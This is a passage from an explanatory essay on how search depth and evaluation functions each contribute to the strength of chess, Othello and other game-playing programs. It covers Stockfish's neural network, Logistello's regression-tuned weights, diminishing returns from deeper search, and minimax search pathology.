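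A less famous test came closer to holding speed constant. Early in 1997, a hardware bug limited a single Deep Blue chip to between 7 and 14 percent of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a personal computer. The chip played ten games against two of the top commercial programs and won them all. Hsu concluded with about 95 percent confidence that it was at least 200 Elo points stronger. That is roughly right, since a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score 76 percent and, ignoring draws, would win ten in a row about 6 percent of the time (0.76^10). The chip's search also differed from its opponents', which may explain part of the result. Hsu warned against treating the result as a measure of real playing strength, because the chip had repeatedly exploited serious positional weaknesses in the other programs. Those weaknesses support the case for evaluation,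 because the commercial programs searched about as fast as the chip and still could not make up for the gaps in their knowledge.

### Othello, where the leader often loses

Othello provides clearer evidence than chess that evaluation makes a program strong. Two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move must pass. When neither side can move, the player with more discs wins.

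An obvious evaluation function is the number of one's own discs minus the opponent's, since that difference decides the game. Paul Rosenbloom, who wrote the program Iago at Carnegie Mellon University, called the strategy of maximising it a "miserable failure" in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*. His example is a game from a tournament in Santa Cruz in January 1981. After 30 moves, a program called The Moor had 32 discs and Iago had two. Iago won by 51 to 13. (Rosenbloom thought that The Moor was probably not using the pure strategy, but was greedy enough to show the problem.)

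The reason is that every move has to flip an enemy disc. The Moor, with 32 discs, could move only where it would capture at least one of Iago's two. Iago had many more discs to capture, so it would probably have more moves to choose from. A player who runs out of safe moves has to make bad ones, such as those that let the opponent take a corner, where a disc can never be flipped.

Having few discs is not a reliable goal either. Rosenbloom shows a position in which Black has seven discs to White's 39, but only two legal moves, both of which give White a corner. Another simple method gives each square a fixed value, high for corners and low for the squares diagonally next to them. An early version of Iago played this way in a tournament in June 1980, where it won three games, lost one and drew one against other programs. Against the world champion, Hiroshi Inoue, it ran out of legal moves,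 so Inoue played six times in a row and won 43–21.

Rosenbloom then rebuilt the evaluation. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Iago measured how secure its discs were on the edges and in the interior, and how many moves each side had and was likely to have later. The new version won all eight of its games in Santa Cruz. Jonathan Cerf, the reigning world champion, judged the top programs there at least equal to the best human players. Rosenbloom had played about ten games of Othello before he started, and he spent around five months on the work.

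He wrote that computing power had not been the main factor in computer Othello, because the programs that finished second to seventh in Santa Cruz ran on microcomputers. This is true of those programs, but Iago ran on a much larger machine, newer than the one it had used in 1980. We therefore can't attribute the improvement between the two tournaments to the evaluation alone.

The failure of disc counting doesn't depend on those results, and it changes how we should read the success of TECH, the chess program that counted only material. TECH relied on more knowledge than it appeared to. Chess players had already worked out what each piece is worth, and material is a good guide to the result because a player who wins a rook usually keeps the advantage. In Othello, an equally simple count measures a lead that can reverse within a few moves, and searching a few plies deeper only finds better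 ways to collect discs too early. Near the end, when the search reaches the last move, the same count becomes exactly right.

### Fitting the weights

Once a programmer has chosen the features, each one needs a weight. Deep Blue's team set most of the weights by hand, which was difficult with 8,000 features. They also used two automated methods. The first adjusted selected weights step by step and flagged features whose weights did not settle on a value, on the theory that these features needed more context. The team then revised several of them, including mobility and king safety. The second compared the machine's choices with those of expert players and found that the weights for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low. The team raised these weights before the rematch and reports some evidence that this improved Deep Blue's play.

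Chess and Othello programmers had tried automated tuning earlier. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Thomas Nitsche used regression in 1982 to bring a chess program's choice of moves closer to a grandmaster's. In a 1984 thesis on Othello, Donald Mitchell fitted the values of positions instead of the choice of moves.

Michael Buro took this further with Logistello, which dominated computer Othello for several years. Buro (1995), in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, started from a large set of Othello positions already classified by outcome and used *logistic regression* to find the weights. The program computes a weighted sum of its features, s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and turns it into a probability of winning:

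P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The method picks the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Suppose it gives each extra legal move a weight of 0.2 and the other terms cancel. A lead of five moves then gives s = 1, which means a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of ten gives s = 2, which means 88 percent. The function that turns s into a probability always increases, so applying it does not change which moves minimax picks. The method helps because a score means the same thing at every stage of the game, so a program can compare a leaf that has 30 discs on the board with one that has 40.

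Buro compared logistic regression with two older statistical methods for setting the weights in an evaluation function. He had versions of the same world-class program play each other in tournaments, and logistic regression gave the best results. This is cleaner evidence that evaluation makes a program strong than most tournament records are, because the versions differed in how Buro set their weights, not in who wrote the search.

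A weighted sum of single features still has a weakness. In Othello, a disc on b2 is usually bad because it lets the opponent take the corner a1. If the player already owns a1, the danger is gone, but a formula with one fixed weight for b2 subtracts the same penalty. In *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, Buro describes a model that gives weights to combinations, such as "own disc on b2 and a1 empty". For each position p, let cᵢ(p) be 1 if combination i is present and 0 if it is not. Given training positions p₁, p₂, … with values v₁, v₂, …, the method chooses the weights that minimise

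Σₖ (vₖ − Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ(pₖ))²

This is the method of least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Logistello's function eventually had about 1.5 million weights, which the computer fitted to 17 million positions in about six hours. It used different weights for each of 13 stages of the game. Evaluating a position was still quick, because the program looked up 51 precomputed pattern values and added them.

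In 1997 Logistello beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. Buro had also improved the program's search with ProbCut, a technique that uses a shallow search to predict whether a deeper one is worth running. Search and evaluation both contributed to the victory, as they had for Deep Blue.

### A new evaluation in the same engine

The closest thing to a controlled test in chess came in August 2020, when the volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free chess engine, added a small neural network as an alternative to the hand-crafted evaluation they had spent years tuning. Users could switch between the two while keeping the same alpha-beta search. The method, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network", came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. The network's basic inputs describe which pieces stand on which squares. A typical move changes only a few of these inputs,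 so the program can update part of its previous calculation instead of starting again.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two matches between the network and the old formula. In the first, each side had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, on one processor thread. The network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a lead of 92.8 Elo points with a margin of error of about two. In the second, with twice the time and eight threads, it led by 89.5 points after 40,000 games. The sample is 3,000 times the size of a typical self-play match from the 1980s.

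According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network roughly halved the number of positions that Stockfish searched per second. Both versions had the same time on the clock, so the new evaluation gained about 90 points despite a slower search. Self-play may inflate this gain, as it does the gain from searching deeper.

Yet some of the gain from evaluation came from searches that the developers had run beforehand. They had trained the network on millions of positions, using scores from searches of moderate depth. The network learned to estimate in one step what Stockfish had needed a search to find.

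Later figures include the effects of other changes. Soon after the first tests, the developers went back to the old formula for positions where one side was far ahead in material, because it was faster in those positions. *Stockfish NNUE* puts the gain from this hybrid at about 20 Elo. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was about 130 Elo points stronger than version 11. That total includes all the improvements made since version 11.

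By 2025 the gap had grown much wider. In *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, Pohl (2025) ran Stockfish 16 with only its hand-crafted evaluation for 14,000 games against 14 other engines and compared its rating with that of the normal version, which uses a neural network. The network added 295 points. Pohl found the biggest difference in what he classes as bad draws, which fell from 21.9 percent to 9.2 percent with the network. He attributed this to the network's better positional judgement.

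Joerg Oster objected that the developers had spent years adapting the search to the network, and that those changes might not help the old evaluation. A reply in the same discussion supports him. Pohl's list already had an entry for "Stockfish final HCE" at 3470, only 14 points below the hand-crafted version of Stockfish 16. If that entry is the last version from before the network, as its name suggests, then nearly three years of work on the search had barely strengthened the program when it used the old evaluation. The 295-point gap would then reflect both the network and the search built around it. Stockfish's documentation, as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, gives a similar gap of about 250 points.

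The developers deleted the hand-crafted evaluation in the summer of 2023, shortly after releasing Stockfish 16, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without it. The deletion lowered the program's rating by only about two Elo points in three tests of 100,000 games each, according to *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023). This is consistent with the larger figures because the tests measured only the loss of the minor role the old formula still had in the hybrid.

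Other engines have made the same change with different results. In the forum thread *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026), Eetu Rantala reported that Ratsu, a much weaker engine than Stockfish, gained 331 points in self-play in the release that replaced its hand-crafted evaluation with a network. The gain depends on how good the old evaluation was, and Stockfish's had been very good.

NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates Stockfish 19 to 5 September 2026. That version is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, which was up to 46 points stronger than version 17. The Stockfish developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by the network of another engine, Leela Chess Zero. People still choose some of the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs for threats between pieces, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Other top engines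 had also adopted both by 2026. The switch to a network slowed the search, but on the highest-end hardware version 18 can still search over 500 million positions per second, about four times Deep Blue's average in the 1997 match.

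## How much search and evaluation each contribute

Tournament results rarely show how much a program owes to its search and how much to its evaluation, because rival programs differ in both. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, tried to vary only the knowledge by matching programs with different amounts of chess knowledge against each other (Schaeffer, 1984). He asked how useful the knowledge was, which parts were important and whether a program could have too much. He presented his results as preliminary.

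Adding knowledge to an evaluation function can weaken a program, both because the knowledge takes time to compute and because terms can overlap. A rook on an open file usually has more legal moves, so a program that rewards both open files and mobility counts part of the same advantage twice. Adding the second term may make the program worse unless the programmer also lowers the weight of the first. The measured value of a term therefore depends on which other terms the program already has, and an experimenter who adds the same terms in a different order may rank them differently.

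### Taking the knowledge out

A cruder experiment comes from a computer chess forum, where Peter Hegger asked in *chess knowledge vs. search depth* whether programs need less positional knowledge as they search deeper. A programmer who posts as CRoberson replied with a test of his engine, Telepath, which had scored 20 points out of 40 in eight games against each of five other engines. When he removed its positional knowledge, it ran ten times as fast and searched three plies deeper in the same time, or five to six plies deeper in highly tactical positions. Against the same opponents, it then drew one game and lost 39.

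Half a point out of 40 corresponds to a deficit of about 760 Elo points, although a score so close to zero gives only a rough figure. Based on early self-play matches, such as Belle's, three extra plies should have gained 600 to 700 points. A ply may have been worth less at the depths Telepath reached, which would explain part of the discrepancy. Self-play may also exaggerate the value of depth, and Telepath's opponents had chess knowledge that the stripped version lacked.

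Another participant, jswaff, objected that the test showed only that three plies were too few to make up for the lost knowledge. The need for knowledge could still shrink as the search gets deeper. CRoberson argued that chess programs never search the whole tree, so programmers have to balance search against knowledge.

Robert Hyatt, one of the programmers of Cray Blitz, said in the thread that his program searched eight plies in 1981, and that he was happy with that depth and working on the evaluation. By the time of the discussion he was reaching 18 to 20 plies and still working on the evaluation. He had not evaluated pins or forks for years, because the search handled them, but he was adding knowledge about pawn structure every week. In his experience, then, searching ten plies deeper changed the kind of knowledge that was useful more than it reduced the amount.

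Hyatt also gave an example of incorrect chess knowledge. For a century or more, players believed that a rook defending against a queen should stay close to its own king. Ken Thompson disproved this by computing the exact results for this endgame. Following the old rule would have made a program play worse.

### The trade-off curve

*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) graphs the relation between search and knowledge. Such a graph could have search effort on one axis and knowledge on the other, with a curve through all the combinations that produce equally strong play. The curve runs from perfect knowledge without search to exhaustive search without knowledge, and every program for an interesting game lies between these extremes.

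If the trade-off curve between search depth and knowledge were a straight line, one more ply would replace the same amount of knowledge in a weak program as in a strong one. The rate is not constant in Junghanns and Schaeffer's revised version of the graph, which they supported with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers.

Comparing three games requires a measure that doesn't depend on the features of any one of them, since a weak pawn has no counterpart in Othello. "Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited" introduced a new metric for this, the "noisy oracle". In computer science, an oracle is a source of answers whose inner workings are ignored. A perfect oracle for a board game would give the true value of every position, and a noisy one is sometimes wrong. This is a natural way to think about an evaluation function, and it works equally well for chess and Othello.

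In chess self-play matches such as Belle's, playing strength had appeared to rise linearly with search depth. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, contrasted this with Othello and checkers, where each additional ply helped less than the one before.

Junghanns and his colleagues plotted results for the Othello program Keyano up to 11 plies against 10, and for the checkers program Chinook up to 21 against 19. The chess results stopped at nine plies against eight, so the chess programs might have shown the same decline if they had searched deeply enough.

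Junghanns and his colleagues argued that the benefit of each extra ply was already declining in chess, but that mistakes were hiding the decline. Chess programs searching up to nine plies still made a high percentage of errors. Suppose, for example, that a program makes a losing mistake on one move in ten, and that searching one ply deeper prevents half of these mistakes. Over 40 moves, the shallower copy makes four mistakes on average and the deeper copy two, so the deeper copy has plenty of opportunities to win.

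If better play reduces the rate to one losing mistake in 200 moves, an extra ply may still prevent half of these mistakes, but in about 74 percent of games neither copy will make one (0.995^40 × 0.9975^40 ≈ 0.74). Most of those games will probably be draws, and the deeper copy's score will be much closer to 50 percent.

The match score is a poor measure of how much each ply improves the choice of moves, because over a long game even a small difference in error rates can decide the result. Junghanns and his colleagues therefore also measured how often the program changed its move when it searched one ply deeper, counting large changes in score separately from small ones. They also plotted the deeper version's score after 10 moves, 15 moves and so on up to 50, alongside the final result.

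This is a good explanation of why a straight line in the match results doesn't have to mean a constant benefit from search. It also weakens the extrapolations that Hsu and others made from such lines, because a trend that holds while programs often make mistakes may not continue once they rarely do.

### When the gains from depth shrink

Direct evidence of the decline in chess required longer matches and deeper searches. Heinz played copies of Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, against each other. In each of seven matches, one copy searched one ply deeper than the other, at depths from five to 12 plies across the matches. An eighth match between identical copies served as a calibration. He ran 17,150 games, 1,050 to 3,000 per match, and later extended the experiment to 3,000 games per match.

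Heinz found with 95 percent confidence that the gains shrank with depth. As both copies searched deeper, the one with the deeper search won fewer games and drew more, while its share of losses stayed fairly steady. One would expect this pattern if losing mistakes were becoming rare. Haworth later recalculated the confidence levels in *Self-Play* and found that they appeared to be higher than Heinz had first suggested.

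A comment on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* page argues that such matches are unfair comparisons, and that six plies against five should be compared with 12 against 10, not 12 against 11, so that the deeper side has the same proportional advantage. The proportions then match in depth but not in computing time, which is the relevant measure for someone deciding whether to buy a faster computer. Each additional ply multiplies the work by about the same factor, whether the search goes from five plies to six or from 11 to 12. The same page cites Ed Schröder's estimate that the factor for his program ProDeo was about two. For such a program, 12 plies against 10 would give the deeper side four times as much computing time, whereas six against five would give it only twice as much.

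The gain from extra search also declines when search is measured in time. The computer chess site rebel13.nl reports self-play results for Stockfish 9, a 2018 version that still used a hand-crafted evaluation. Doubling the speed gained fewer Elo points at longer time controls, when the program was already searching deeper. Some of this decline may come from chess itself. If the game is a draw with best play, two copies will draw more often as they get stronger, and the faster one will have fewer chances to win.

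Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Search Versus Knowledge Revisited Again*, confirmed that the gains from deeper search shrink in chess and found that the amount of knowledge a program has affects when this decline begins to show. If errors hide the decline, it should appear earlier in a program with more knowledge, because that program makes fewer errors at a given depth. The matches with Hitech and Lotech suggested this but were too short to establish it.

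Guid and Bratko (2007) studied the value of deeper search with a *go-deep* experiment, in which a program searches the same position to increasing depths and the experimenter records how its choice changes. They ran Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. The returns from deeper search depended on the quality of the program's evaluation function and on the value of the position. Because the programs did not play against copies of themselves, the objection that self-play exaggerates the gain from depth does not apply to this result.

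### Search and evaluation on the same clock

A program usually has a fixed amount of time per move, so a slower evaluation has to improve play enough to make up for the reduced search. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program spends one microsecond per position on generating moves and other work, and another microsecond on a simple evaluation. If a richer evaluation takes five microseconds, the program needs six microseconds per position instead of two, so it searches a third as many positions.

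If each ply multiplies the work by six, searching a third as many positions costs log 3 / log 6 ≈ 0.61 of a ply. Suppose that the richer evaluation is worth 90 Elo points when both versions search to the same depth. Whether it is worth having then depends on what a ply is worth:

| Illustrative case | Value of one ply | Depth lost | Cost of lost depth | Value of knowledge | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
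| Slow computer | 200 Elo | 0.61 ply | 123 Elo | 90 Elo | −33 Elo |
| Fast computer | 80 Elo | 0.61 ply | 49 Elo | 90 Elo | +41 Elo |
| Slow computer, faster evaluation code | 200 Elo | 0.23 ply | 45 Elo | 90 Elo | +45 Elo |

The extra knowledge makes the program stronger on the fast computer but weaker on the slow one, where it searches only a few plies and needs them all. In the last row, the programmer has reduced the time for the richer evaluation from five microseconds to two. The knowledge now makes up for the lost search depth even on the slow computer, although the formula gives the same scores as before.

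The example assumes for simplicity that the knowledge is always worth 90 points at equal depth, but that value also changes and may fall to zero for knowledge of forks and pins.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for Stockfish's neural network, which halved the search speed and still gained about 90 points. If halving the speed reduces the depth by one ply, and a ply is worth about 50 points in a modern selective search, then the network was worth about 140 points at equal depth. In the forum thread *Search speed vs evaluation complexity*, Alex S asked whether any strong engine searches few plies and spends its time on evaluation instead. Another programmer replied that the latest engines combine a highly selective search with a network that is relatively slow to compute. The selective search leaves fewer positions to evaluate, so the engine can spend more time on each one.

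In the board game Lines of Action, each player tries to connect all their pieces into one group. The program MC-LOA chooses its moves by simulating many games to the end. Programmers usually keep the choice of moves in such simulations simple so that they can run more of them, but a new version of MC-LOA ran a two-ply alpha-beta search at every step of every simulation. This cut the number of simulations by more than half, yet the new version scored about 60 percent against earlier ones. The result shows that examining more positions is not always the best use of time, but it supports neither side of the dispute, because the more careful choice of moves came partly from search itself.

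Because of these dependencies, nobody can assign a fixed percentage of a program's strength to each part. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a simple program has a rating of 1500, and that deeper search alone would raise it to 2100, better evaluation alone to 1800, and both together to 2300. Evaluation accounts for 300 of the 800 points gained (37.5 percent) if the programmer improves it first, but only 200 (25 percent) if the programmer improves search first. The finished program is the same either way, so it gives no reason to prefer one percentage over the other.

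Improvements to search and evaluation can partly replace each other, as when a deeper search finds the forks that an evaluation term used to detect. They can also reinforce each other, producing a larger gain together than the sum of their separate gains, as seems to have happened with Stockfish's network and the search built around it. A measurement of how much the evaluation contributes is therefore valid only for the search, speed and opponents used in the test.

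### Judging an evaluation function on its own

Programmers usually tune an evaluation function by changing a few weights by hand, playing many games against other programs and interpreting the results. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, call this process ad hoc and attribute it to the lack of a direct metric. A game result reflects the rest of the program as well as the evaluation function, so a measure of evaluation quality that did not involve playing games would help.

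Gomboc and his colleagues describe a study by Hartmann that directly related features of 62,965 positions from grandmaster games to who won. Material was the most important factor, and all the others together contributed about as much. This comes close to a percentage, but it divides the credit only among features of positions in human games and leaves out search.

Others have counted how often a program picks the same move as a strong player, but this measure is limited because many positions have no single best move. The Deep Thought team fitted the program's weights to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games and found that agreeing with grandmasters more often was "not really the same thing" as playing better. In earlier work, Marsland found that tuning a program to rank the recommended moves fairly high was effective, but trying to force them above all the alternatives was counterproductive.

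Gomboc and his colleagues proposed to compare judgements of positions instead of moves. Minimax uses only the order of the scores, so they argued that a metric should also look only at the order. They chose *Kendall's tau*, a standard statistic for the agreement between two rankings. It takes every possible pair of positions and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If C is the number of pairs on which they agree, D the number on which they disagree and n the number of positions, and there are no ties, then

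τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is +1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose that an expert ranks four positions from best to worst for White, and a program scores them +1.2, +0.4, +0.6 and −0.5 in that order. The program agrees with the expert on five of the six pairs and disagrees only on the middle two positions, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Doubling or cubing the program's scores leaves τ unchanged, as it should. A method that minimises squared errors would treat the cubed scores as very different.

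In his master's thesis of the same title, Gomboc (2004) took the expert judgements from *Chess Informant*, a periodical in which annotators use standard symbols to show which side stands better. He used 649,698 positions, which make about 211 billion pairs, so he needed a faster way to compute tau than checking each pair. He then used a computer to adjust 11 weights in the evaluation function of Crafty, Hyatt's later chess program, to raise tau. In one experiment, all 11 weights started at an arbitrary value of 50. The tuned weights performed about as well as those Hyatt had set by hand.

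This result is impressive for an automatic method that started with arbitrary weights, and it shows that tau measures something relevant to playing strength. However, Gomboc had to play matches to establish this, and the tuned version did not surpass the original. The metric also weights pairs of positions from unrelated games equally, whereas a search compares only positions that can arise from the same root. A formula might reliably distinguish won games from lost ones and still choose poorly between two quiet moves.

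The metric also did not fully separate evaluation from search, because Gomboc let Crafty search before it assessed each position. Crafty searched 16,384 positions per assessment in one set of experiments and 1,024 in another. Searching first makes sense for positions that are not quiescent, but it means that tau measures the agreement between an expert and a small search that uses Crafty's formula.

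Work on other programs suggests that the best evaluation weights depend on how deeply the program searches. The Deep Thought team got better weights when the program searched deeper during tuning. Schaeffer and two colleagues, who trained Chinook's weights automatically, got the best results when they used as much search in training as the program would use in play. The best weights for a program that searches five plies may therefore not be the best for one that searches 15, and the worse of two evaluation functions could become the better one if both programs ran on faster computers and searched deeper.

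## Why looking ahead improves a faulty evaluation

In the self-play matches, programs played better when they searched deeper, although the gains shrank with depth. It is not obvious why deeper search helps, because an evaluation function makes mistakes and minimax treats its scores as the exact values of finished games. In statistical terms, as Abramson (1985) argued in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a program should estimate the minimax value of a position, but it computes the minimax of many estimates, which is generally different.

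Around 1980, two researchers independently found that the objection is serious. Don Beal, a computer scientist in London, analysed a simple model of a game. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he was surprised to find that the values minimax passed back up the tree were slightly less trustworthy than the evaluations they came from. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, described an infinite class of game trees in which deeper search makes decisions worse, an effect called *search pathology*. It occurs only when the search stops before the end of the game, because a program that reaches the end has exact values.

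### How errors move up the tree

Suppose that every position in a game is either won or lost for the player to move, that there are always two legal moves, and that the evaluation function gets each leaf wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A program that looks one ply ahead classifies a position as won if at least one of the two moves appears to win.

If both moves actually lose, the program calls the position won when it misjudges at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If one move wins and the other loses, the program calls the position lost when it misjudges the winning move and gets the losing move right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If both moves win, it calls the position lost only when it misjudges both, which has probability 0.1² = 0.01.

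Looking one ply further nearly doubled the error rate for lost positions, because a single error in the mover's favour is enough to make the maximum wrong. It lowered the error rate for won positions, slightly when there was one winning move and tenfold when there were two. Whether search helps depends on how often a player has more than one good move.

The difference becomes large when we repeat the calculation level by level. Suppose the program has to choose between a winning move and a losing one, and tosses a coin if they look equally good. The table shows how often it chooses correctly in two extreme games, one where every won position further down the tree has a single winning move and one where both moves win.

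| Search depth in plies | One winning move | Two winning moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 86% | 90% |
| 3 | 83% | 97% |
| 4 | 77% | 96% |
| 5 | 73% | 99.7% |

At two plies in the game with one winning move, for example, the program misjudges the good move with probability 0.19 and the bad one with probability 0.09, so it chooses correctly with probability 1 − (0.19 + 0.09)/2 = 0.86. As the search gets deeper, this probability falls towards 0.5, the same as choosing at random. The evaluation function is equally accurate in both games and at all depths.

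A similar calculation gives a rough rule for games with b moves in each position. When errors are rare, a lost position looks won about b times as often as the program misjudges a single reply, because misjudging any of the b replies is enough. One level higher, this mostly matters in positions with only one winning move, because if there were two, the program would usually judge at least one of them correctly. If a share p of won positions has only one winning move, two plies of search multiply the error rate by about b × p, which reduces errors if p is less than 1/b. Levene and Fenner (2001) report in *The effect of mobility on minimaxing of game trees* that the mathematician Schrüfer derived a condition of this form.

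### The board-splitting game

The standard example of search pathology is a game that Judea Pearl devised as a simple model, with the same number of moves in every position. It starts with a square board that has a random 1 or 0 on each square. The first player cuts the board vertically into equal parts, keeps one and discards the rest. The second player cuts what remains horizontally and does the same. They alternate until one square is left. The horizontal splitter wins if that square holds a 1, and otherwise the vertical splitter wins.

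An obvious evaluation function counts the 1s. Nau showed that this function is fairly accurate and becomes more accurate as the board gets smaller. But it can be badly wrong, because the arrangement also matters. On a four-by-four board with two-way cuts, a full row of 1s wins for the horizontal splitter even if the other 12 squares hold 0s, because that player can keep the part containing the row at every turn. Similarly, a full column of 0s wins for the vertical splitter even if the other 12 squares hold 1s.

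Programs that used the count chose worse moves when they searched deeper, if the board was large enough and the players cut it into enough parts. The rule of thumb above may explain why. With two-way cuts, the game is fair when about 38 percent of the squares hold a 1. The player to move then has a winning position about 62 percent of the time, and in about 76 percent of these positions only one of the two moves wins, which is well above the limit of 50 percent. The rule is only approximate here, since the count gets more accurate as the search approaches the end of the game. Abramson found no pathology on his smaller boards.

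One remedy is to replace minimax. If two moves each have a 60 percent chance of winning, minimax values the position at 60 percent. The *product rule* treats the two chances as independent and calculates the chance that at least one move wins, which is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84 percent. *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax* (Nau, Purdom and Tzeng, 1985) compared the two rules, and a compromise between them, on 1,600 random boards. Each pair of opponents played every board twice, switching who went first, and only boards on which one side won both games counted. With an eight-ply search, the product rule beat minimax on 69 percent of those boards, and the compromise beat minimax on 77 percent.

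These rules have a serious practical disadvantage. Every leaf affects the result, so a program cannot use alpha-beta to skip some of them. Nau, Purdom and Tzeng also mention a student's finding that minimax does much better than either alternative in Othello. Which rule is best depends on the game and the evaluation function.

Abramson kept minimax and improved the evaluation function instead. His version still counted 1s, but it first checked for a few patterns that guarantee a win, such as a full row of 1s or a full column of 0s, and gave those positions extreme scores. In each test, two players with the same evaluation function played 100 random games, and one searched deeper. The improved function showed no pathology in any case where the plain count had. It also helped on boards where the count had behaved normally. In 12-ply games, a player whose first search reached the tenth ply won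 66 of 100 games with the count and 90 with the improved function.

The improvement from 66 to 90 is too large to be chance, but Abramson tested only a few board sizes and acknowledged that experiments cannot prove a function free of pathology. He also gave a theoretical argument for why the cure works. If an evaluation function does not recognise forced wins, a program using it becomes less likely to choose them as it searches deeper, because the errors grow over more levels.

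### Why chess mostly escapes

Pearl proposed that chess avoids pathology because its tree contains many early endings, such as checkmates, which he called *traps*. A deeper search reaches more of them, and their values are exact. He calculated that in a uniform tree, the evaluation function would have to become more than 50 percent more accurate with each ply to avoid pathology. Ordinary evaluation functions do not improve that fast, but exact values among the estimates can compensate. Abramson extended the idea from finished games to any position that a program can recognise as a forced win.

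Experiments with kalah, a game in which players collect stones from a board, pose a problem for this account. A game of kalah can end early because one player has no move. In *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching*, Chi and Nau compared ordinary kalah with a version in which that player skips a turn instead. If minimax works because of traps, it should do better in the ordinary game, but it did worse. At seven plies, minimax beat the product rule in 42 percent of the decisive pairs of games in ordinary kalah, and in 70 percent in the version without early endings.

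Chi and Nau explain the results by how often the evaluation function ranks two positions in the wrong order. They looked at pairs of alternative moves in which one loses by force but scores at least as high as the other, and estimated the probability that the other wins by force. This was 26 percent in ordinary kalah and 23 percent in kalah without early endings. However, they compared minimax with another rule rather than comparing minimax at different depths. Their result weakens the explanation based on early endings but does not refute it.

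Nau proposed a different explanation, based on similarity between neighbouring positions. He had compared two closely related classes of games, only one of which was pathological, and the comparison suggested that pathology is less likely when the positions a player can choose between tend to be about equally strong (Nau 1983). In board splitting, the two halves of a board are unrelated random patterns, but in chess a player who is a queen ahead will usually still be a queen ahead after any sensible move. When neighbouring positions are similar in this way, won positions tend to have several winning moves, as in the right-hand column of the earlier table.

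The number of values an evaluation function can return also matters. The program in that table could only label positions as won or lost, so it often had to choose at random between tied moves. In the game with one winning move, it did this in 18 percent of cases at one ply and 39 percent at five. A function with more values leaves fewer ties. The way researchers modelled the errors may have been misleading too. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), Luštrek and colleagues showed in 2005 that a realistic model of the error might be enough to make pathology disappear.

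Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought these explanations together. Pathology depended most on three factors: the number of moves in each position, the similarity between neighbouring positions, and the number of distinct values the evaluation function can give. It was strongest when there were many moves, little similarity and few distinct values.

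Nau and colleagues tested the predictions in two chess endgames, a modified form of kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a single player slides numbered tiles. The trends matched the predictions, and all three games contained situations in which looking further ahead was harmful. They concluded that pathology is more common than people had thought. But such situations are exceptions in chess. A program can play a few endings worse when it searches deeper and still gain hundreds of Elo points over whole games.

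### Monte Carlo tree search

Pathology also occurs in programs that do not use minimax. *Monte Carlo tree search* adds one position to its tree at a time. At each step, the program follows moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried, evaluates a new position, and updates the average score of every position along the path. An exploration constant determines how much it favours rarely tried moves. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) examined whether more search could make such a program choose worse moves.

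They invented a family of games with a setting called the *critical rate*. In each won position, one move is guaranteed to keep the win, and every other move loses it with a probability equal to the critical rate. When the rate is 0, every move keeps the win, and when it is 1, only one move does. The two columns of the earlier table correspond to these extremes.

Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 steps. To make the evaluation realistic, they drew its scores from the distributions of Stockfish's scores for won and lost chess positions. With a critical rate of 1, longer searches led to worse decisions under every combination of settings in their main experiment. At 0.9, this happened mostly in games with many moves and in searches with a high exploration constant. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

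They also proved that with a critical rate of 1 and a large enough exploration constant, more search is harmful even if the evaluation function is perfect, because the program averages its evaluations. Suppose each position has two moves. Right after the good move, all positions are won, and right after the bad move, none are, a difference of 100 percentage points. One ply later the difference is 50 points, then 25, and it continues to halve. A program that explores all branches evenly therefore averages over more and more positions where the share of wins barely depends on the first move. Minimax with a perfect evaluation function would not have this problem.

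However, minimax also showed pathology with the realistic evaluation, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. This fits the earlier finding about similarity but not the one about fineness, because the scores took many distinct values. Nguyen and Ramanujan suggest the shape of the errors may matter as well as the number of values.

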